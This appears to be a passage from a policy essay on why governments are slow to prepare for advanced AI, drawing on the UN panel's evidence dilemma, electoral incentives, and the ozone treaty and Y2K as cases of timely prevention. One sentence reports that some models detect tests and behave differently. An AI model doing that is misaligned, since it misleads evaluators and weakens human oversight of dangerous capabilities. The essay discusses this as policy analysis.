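The UN panel describes the difficulty facing policymakers as an evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make good decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, puts more weight on the opposite danger as well: governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. (Yoshua Bengio chaired that review and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is not entirely independent.)

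The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but adds a problem of speed. Collingridge assumed that governments that waited would eventually learn what they needed to know, but with AI, the system they learn about may no longer be in use. The United Nations panel cites doubling times of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI systems can handle. At those rates, the newest systems at the end of an eighteen-month study can handle tasks about 6 to 23 times as long as the systems in the study could.

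Faster studies would help only partly, because the tests themselves have problems. Many benchmarks are already too easy, and the answers to others may have been in a model's training data. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which is especially troubling in tests for dangerous behavior.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. All of these require money, and several require access that only developers can give.

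### Three explanations for late planning

Officials may have underestimated AI, lacked evidence about it, or understood it well enough and chosen to wait. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Underestimation | Governments act soon after a surprise, and those that expect the most from AI prepare the most |
| Missing evidence | Governments with better access and more technical staff act first |
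| Deliberate delay | Governments hold back even when they expect a lot and have evidence, and act when rivals, companies or voters change the incentives |

The view that governments underestimated AI progress fits 2023 quite well. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release, as one would expect from governments that had just been surprised. Some politicians still expect the most advanced AI to take a long time. In a Lords debate in early 2026, a peer said most experts predicted artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Westminster Brief). That is close to the 2042 date from the latest large survey of AI researchers. If it arrives earlier, both the peer and the experts will have underestimated the pace of progress.

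The idea that governments plan too little because they underestimate AI fits the Trump administration badly. Its officials call the technology "super intelligence," and iDNES.cz reports that Trump, when announcing his new task force, noted that many people expect AI to affect humanity more than the industrial revolution did. If governments prepared in proportion to their expectations, this one would be preparing more than any other. Trump may still underestimate the danger, since he doesn't share the fear that AI will escape human control, but a better forecast of AI's capabilities would not necessarily change his judgment of its effects.

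Missing evidence handicaps governments. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up. Legislators can be further behind than ministries. In Britain, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the AI Security Institute in July and waited almost two months for a confirmed reply.

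But this explanation doesn't fully account for Britain, which has better access than nearly any other government and still has no law on advanced models. The institute's tests do seem to have influenced narrower decisions. If a model can find software flaws, the government has good reason to pay for finding them first, and the October budget included £70 million for a centre to do that. The same test doesn't show whether a licensing law would work.

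President Biden's executive order required AI developers to share test results with the US government. President Trump cancelled the order without creating a similar requirement, so the government gave up evidence it had a right to. That decision would need explaining if officials were waiting for better evidence.

**Deliberate delay** explains this more easily. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, The Straits Times reported. The peer who mentioned 2040 gave a similar reason, saying that Britain was in a "global battle". The campaign against state laws is especially hard to explain any other way. A government that was merely uncertain could have let California and New York try different rules and learned from the results, though companies fairly complain that following dozens of different laws is expensive.

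Rivalry with China doesn't explain everything either. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By May 2026, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, although none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. But a government worried mainly about losing its lead would more likely have refused, so lobbying seems to have mattered.

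People can apply this explanation to any inaction, so it is more convincing when policy moves with the incentives while the evidence stays the same. The FRONTIER Act is a fairly good example. Trahan published her plan to protect stronger state laws on 19 November, about two weeks after the elections. AI had hardly changed since then, but her party was about to control the House. She may have wanted the stronger version all along, in which case the election only gave her more power to pursue it.

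Deliberate delay is the explanation that best fits American federal policy. Britain's case looks more mixed. Its government has good evidence on security risks, but it is unsure what a law should contain and strongly wants to attract AI companies. Many other countries cannot inspect advanced models at all, and that lack of capacity is probably enough to explain their slow planning.

### Why voters may not reward preparation

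Politicians also have an electoral reason to wait, one that is not specific to AI. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with county results in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party when their county received disaster relief, but Healy and Malhotra detected no reward for spending on preparedness, such as measures to reduce flood damage.

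Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of future damage. The figure depends on assumptions about how long the benefits last, and it comes from floods and storms, which happen often enough to measure. Nobody could calculate a similar figure for an AI catastrophe that has never occurred. Their finding about voters applies better to AI, because voters don't see the disasters that a politician prevents, whatever the cause.

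Voters may have sensible reasons for this. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters often can't tell whether a preventive project is necessary or a waste of money that benefits a politician's friends. By contrast, voters can see that a flooded town needs help. If so, independent experts who can vouch for a precaution would make it easier for politicians to support one.

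The 2026 midterms partly fit this pattern. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But according to WilmerHale, candidates campaigned on concerns about lost jobs, higher electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters already see these problems or expect them soon. A politician could respond to all three without preparing for anything that advanced AI might do in 2030.

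Electoral incentives make preparation less likely, but they don't rule it out. California and New York both passed laws on catastrophic risk in 2025, before the worst incidents.

### The office that Congress closed

Political decisions can leave governments without evidence. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans oversaw the office, which produced roughly 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending stopped funding the office, which cost a little over $20 million a year. Critics said that its reports took too long and that Congress could get the same advice elsewhere.

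The complaint about speed has some merit. A report that takes two years can arrive after the vote, and on AI it would also describe obsolete systems. But closing the office didn't give Congress faster advice. Congress had no sizeable replacement until 2019, when its audit agency set up a dedicated science and technology team.

The lack of federal AI law is hard to blame on the closure, because the British Parliament has had its own science office since 1989 and has not passed an AI law either. Expert advice makes a good law easier to write, but it doesn't make legislators want to pass it.

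### Preparing early or waiting

The strongest case for early preparation assumes that AI will soon speed up research itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, argues that this could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Companies' computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper. Together these would increase the number of AI "researchers" that companies can run by a factor of

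$$2.5\times10=25$$

each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once the AI researchers collectively matched the human ones, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it does now.

Institutions would not speed up to match faster technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having only a day to decide would have led to a much riskier choice.

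They accept that governments could leave some problems until later, because advanced AI might itself give good advice on them. But other problems may arrive before that advice is available, and some agreements are possible only in advance. For example, countries may be willing to promise to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but once one country is in the lead, it would have little reason to make that promise.

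The growth figures are less decisive than they look. A quantity that grows 25-fold a year can still be too small to matter for some time, and adding researchers helps little when they all have to wait for an experiment to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development would speed up less than mathematics. If "AI as Normal Technology" is right that adoption will be slow, governments would also have more time to respond to new discoveries.

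A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a danger is real, that it would cause damage *H*, and that a rule against it costs *C*. A rule made now would prevent a share *a* of the damage. A government that waits pays for the rule only if the danger proves real, but the late rule prevents a share *w*. Acting now has the lower expected cost when

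$$p\,(a-w)\,H>(1-p)\,C.$$

If there is a 10% chance of a trillion dollars in damage, and an early rule would prevent 50% of it (*a*) while a later rule would prevent 40% (*w*), the early rule is worthwhile if it costs less than about $11 billion. If waiting loses nothing (*a* = *w*), early action isn't worthwhile however large the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect *w* to be very low for some problems because events will move too fast. People who prefer to wait often think *a* is low because they expect lawmakers to write rules for the wrong technology.

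In the 1990s the United States had a rule much like today's compute thresholds. It restricted exports of fast computers to countries such as China, using a limit on operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop machine as a supercomputer that the government classed as a weapon. Officials raised the limit for military buyers from 2 billion operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion in 2002, and Congress's auditors called the system ineffective in 2000. Whenever officials were late to raise the limit, it restricted machines that buyers could easily get elsewhere.

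Colorado's law is a weaker example. Some companies prepared for duties in the 2024 version that never took effect, but the state replaced that version under pressure from lawsuits and industry, not because AI had made concerns about discrimination in hiring obsolete.

The argument for waiting is therefore stronger against detailed technical limits than against measures that produce evidence. Governments can require companies to report serious incidents without guessing which kind of model will be dangerous in 2030. Companies would have to write the reports and officials would have to read them even if AI progress stalled, but a government that is waiting for evidence could use them to tell whether it is still safe to wait.

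## The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug: preparation that came in time

People sometimes prepare before most of the damage happens. The ozone layer shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that destroy it while scientists were still arguing about how much harm those chemicals did. In the late 1990s companies and governments fixed computers that would have misread the year 2000. The ozone treaty has few critics today, but people still argue about whether the computer repairs were a waste of money.

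### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then reacts with ozone:

$$\text{Cl}+\text{O}_3\to\text{ClO}+\text{O}_2,\qquad \text{ClO}+\text{O}\to\text{Cl}+\text{O}_2.$$

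The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1978, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community cut CFC use in aerosols by only 30% and capped production capacity well above what its factories were making. World CFC production fell for a few years, then rose again as makers of refrigerators, foams and electronics bought more.

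Meanwhile the scientific case seemed to weaken. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. When countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted anything like it. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

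On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to hold their use of CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. Developing countries got ten more years. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators set aside the ozone loss over Antarctica because nobody had established its cause. In September 1987, research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high. NASA announced this two weeks after the signing.

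### Faster cuts without a new treaty

Halving CFC use would not have stopped chlorine from building up, since CFCs last for fifty to a hundred years in the air. But the negotiators had included a way to tighten the cuts. Expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Any country can then propose an adjustment, which changes the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers. The country must circulate its proposal six months before a meeting. If countries can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided that most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting support it. The 1987 text instead required the majority to represent half of the world's consumption. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, even those that voted against it.

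In London in 1990, the members moved from halving CFCs to ending them by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. The original schedule would have let an industrial country use about eighteen times its 1986 amount over the thirty years from 1990:

$$3.5\times1+5\times0.8+21.5\times0.5\approx18.$$

The Copenhagen schedule allowed about four and a half times that amount, a quarter as much, and then none.

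Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, while an adjustment binds all members within about a year. The 2016 Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and don't harm ozone but do warm the climate. Ten years later, 22 of the protocol's 198 members haven't ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

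The members have also paid to help developing countries replace the chemicals, through a fund created at the 1990 meeting. China and India joined the protocol soon after that meeting. allAfrica reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, just under half of it left over from earlier years.

### The state of the ozone layer

In their most recent full assessment, from 2022, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report was due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

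Single years are a poor guide to the recovery. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reports that the 2025 hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season. On 16 September 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026) reported WMO's good news about the 2025 hole. Two days later, the 2026 hole reached its greatest extent. It averaged about 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributed its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica.

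The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals is a steadier measure. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared, from a peak in about 2000. NASA's Paul Newman estimated in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak. American government scientists now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s; a year earlier they said the late 2060s. The change may only be rounding, but there is reason to fear a delay.

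The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Its drafters expected only about 0.5% of these feedstocks to escape and their use to decline. Use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to an April 2026 study in *Nature Communications* described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these figures imply emissions about nineteen times what a 0.5% leak would have caused at the 2000 level of use. The study estimates that the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. It must define recovery differently from the 2022 assessment, which gave 2040 for most of the world. Even this very successful treaty relied on a forecast that turned out badly wrong, and its members have yet to close the resulting gap in the treaty.

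The delay is small compared with what the treaty prevented. Newman and colleagues simulated a world without it in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). They assumed emissions would have grown by 3% a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

### Why governments agreed before the science was settled

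Few companies made CFCs, most of them in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, so a small group of governments could control nearly all production. The largest producer, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply but earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs. DuPont and the American industry association publicly supported international limits in 1986. American producers had already lost their domestic aerosol market, while their European competitors still had theirs, and Congress was considering stricter rules for American firms alone. DuPont could also expect to sell the replacements.

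The United States had a strong reason to act even if other countries didn't. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion. Cass Sunstein reports these figures in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). They depend on how one values lives saved many decades later, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if they were overstated tenfold. A government that accepted the estimate could therefore act without knowing exactly how much ozone the world would lose.

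Other countries might still have let the Americans pay for the cuts, or taken over the production that members gave up. The protocol discouraged this by banning members from importing CFCs from non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade measures were essential, because once most large markets had joined, staying out cost more than joining.

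Substitutes were less ready than people now tend to assume. Spray cans could easily use other gases, but DuPont had cut back its search for new refrigerants around 1980 and said in 1986 that developing them would take about five more years. Electronics companies used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and many thought they had no good alternative until AT&T announced in early 1988 that a solvent made partly from citrus fruit would work. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives much of the credit for the later cuts to the protocol's technology panels, which brought together engineers from the industries that had to change. Governments needed some confidence that substitutes would appear, but the treaty gave companies a reason to find them.

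The ozone hole also made the danger easy to picture. The negotiators can't have been swayed by it as scientific evidence if they had agreed to ignore it, but ministers and voters had seen the satellite images.

### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A program that uses such years to calculate the age of someone born in 1965 gets the right answer in 1999, because 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 65 = −65 and may then reject the record, or drop the minus sign and treat the person as 65.

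One remedy was to store all four digits, which meant changing every file and program that used the date. A cheaper one was windowing, in which the program guesses the century from a dividing year *p*:

$$Y=\begin{cases}2000+y & \text{if } y<p,\\ 1900+y & \text{if } y\ge p.\end{cases}$$

With *p* = 20, the program reads 19 as 2019 but 20 as 1920. Some of the programmers who chose that value must have expected somebody to replace their software within twenty years. *New Scientist* reported in January 2020 that some of these systems were failing.

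Neither repair was hard to make in a single program, but it was hard to find every date in millions of lines of old code and then test systems that exchanged data with one another. When Chrysler tested an assembly plant in 1997 by setting its clocks forward, the security system wouldn't let people out.

### Who organised the repair

The deadline was clear from the start, but few organisations prepared early. The computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about two-digit years since at least the 1960s. The US Social Security Administration began work in 1989, after noticing that its programs couldn't handle repayments due after 1999. Most companies began in the second half of the 1990s, after the consultant Peter de Jager had publicised the problem in a 1993 *Computerworld* article, *Doomsday 2000*.

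Each owner had to repair its own systems, so governments mostly urged them to act, checked their progress and shared information. President Clinton created a council in February 1998 under John Koskinen, a former budget official, and a congressional subcommittee graded federal agencies on their progress. Regulators inspected banks. Companies' lawyers had been advising them to keep quiet about the problem, so a law of October 1998 gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they disclosed. Britain set up an agency called Action 2000. From early 1999, a centre partly funded by the World Bank connected the national coordinators.

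The US Commerce Department estimated that preparing for the year 2000 bug cost the United States about $100 billion, or about $365 per resident. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of that total. The consultancy Gartner had estimated a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are rough, partly because many firms used the deadline to replace old computers that they would have had to replace soon anyway.

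### The dispute over whether it was needed

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon could not process some spy satellite images for several hours, apparently because of a faulty repair. A more serious fault went unnoticed for months. A computer at a hospital in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

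Sceptics point out that very little went wrong in countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argues that most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke. He notes that small businesses and schools in rich countries had often prepared little and also had few problems.

The US Senate's special committee on the year 2000 problem defended the repair work in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and those that started late could copy solutions that others had paid for. Many also used software that American companies had already repaired. Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, has since argued that his teams found and corrected many faults that would have caused serious failures.

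The defence works well against the comparison with Russia, but less well against Quiggin's small businesses, which did depend on computers. Many of them had bought standard software that its makers had repaired. Their lack of serious problems at New Year suggests that similar firms gained little by paying consultants to check everything again, but it doesn't show that the makers' repairs were unnecessary.

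An invented example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose checking a system costs $10,000 and one system in twenty would otherwise fail. If a failure costs $50,000, waiting costs an average of $2,500 per system, which is less than the check. If the system is a bank's ledger and a failure costs $5 million, waiting costs an average of $250,000. A sensible firm would therefore have checked the ledger but not the first system. Many firms checked both kinds, because managers feared lawsuits and nobody would blame them for being too careful.

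But the average understates the risk of waiting when many systems can fail on the same day. A firm can usually hire a programmer to repair one broken system, but not when thousands of other firms need programmers at once.

The evidence supports repairing critical systems, such as those at banks and utilities, but not spending the full $100 billion. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much of that money was wasted.

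### Why successful prevention looks like waste

A quiet New Year was what people should have expected if the danger was real and the repair worked, and also if there had never been much danger. Suppose someone thought in 1999 that there was a 50% chance of a serious danger, and that the repair had a 95% chance of preventing it. After a quiet night, the chance that the danger had been real is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times1}\approx0.49.$$

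The quiet night of 31 December 1999 was weak evidence that the year 2000 bug had never been a serious threat, because successful repairs would also have prevented failures. Yet many people took it as proof that they had been fooled, and the repairs looked more foolish the better they had worked. Voters also rarely reward spending on preparedness.

People have to judge whether prevention was needed from evidence other than the final outcome, such as faults found in tests or failures in similar systems that nobody repaired. Such evidence is easier to get for the ozone treaty, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air every year and see their effect in the hole that still opens over Antarctica. Scientists can also detect violations. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and other researchers traced much of the increase to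 eastern China, where it soon stopped. Owners of repaired computers had nothing comparable to measure after 1 January 2000.

### The conditions for acting in time

| Condition | Ozone layer | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists could explain the cause step by step | Yes | Yes |
| A remedy existed or seemed within reach | Yes | Yes |
| Those who paid would gain even if others did nothing | Yes, for the United States | Yes, for most owners of critical systems |
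| Somebody checked progress | Expert panels and national reports | Regulators, legislators and national coordinators |
| A few companies could solve most of it | Yes | No |
| Penalties for staying out | Yes, through trade | No general penalty |
| Visible damage before most of the work | Yes | Mostly in tests |
| Rules that could tighten later | Yes | No |
| A deadline nobody could move | No | Yes |

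The first four conditions are plausible reasons for both successes, but two cases can't show that any of the conditions is necessary. Testing that would require comparing the two successes with problems that people tackled too late, some of which may have met the same conditions.

The fixed deadline for the year 2000 bug probably mattered less than it seems to. Governments protected the ozone layer without one, and most companies still put off fixing the bug until the last few years. The deadline helped mainly because nobody could postpone the work past it. The ozone negotiators had to set their own dates, and their first schedule was too slow, but the adjustment procedure let them correct it three years later.
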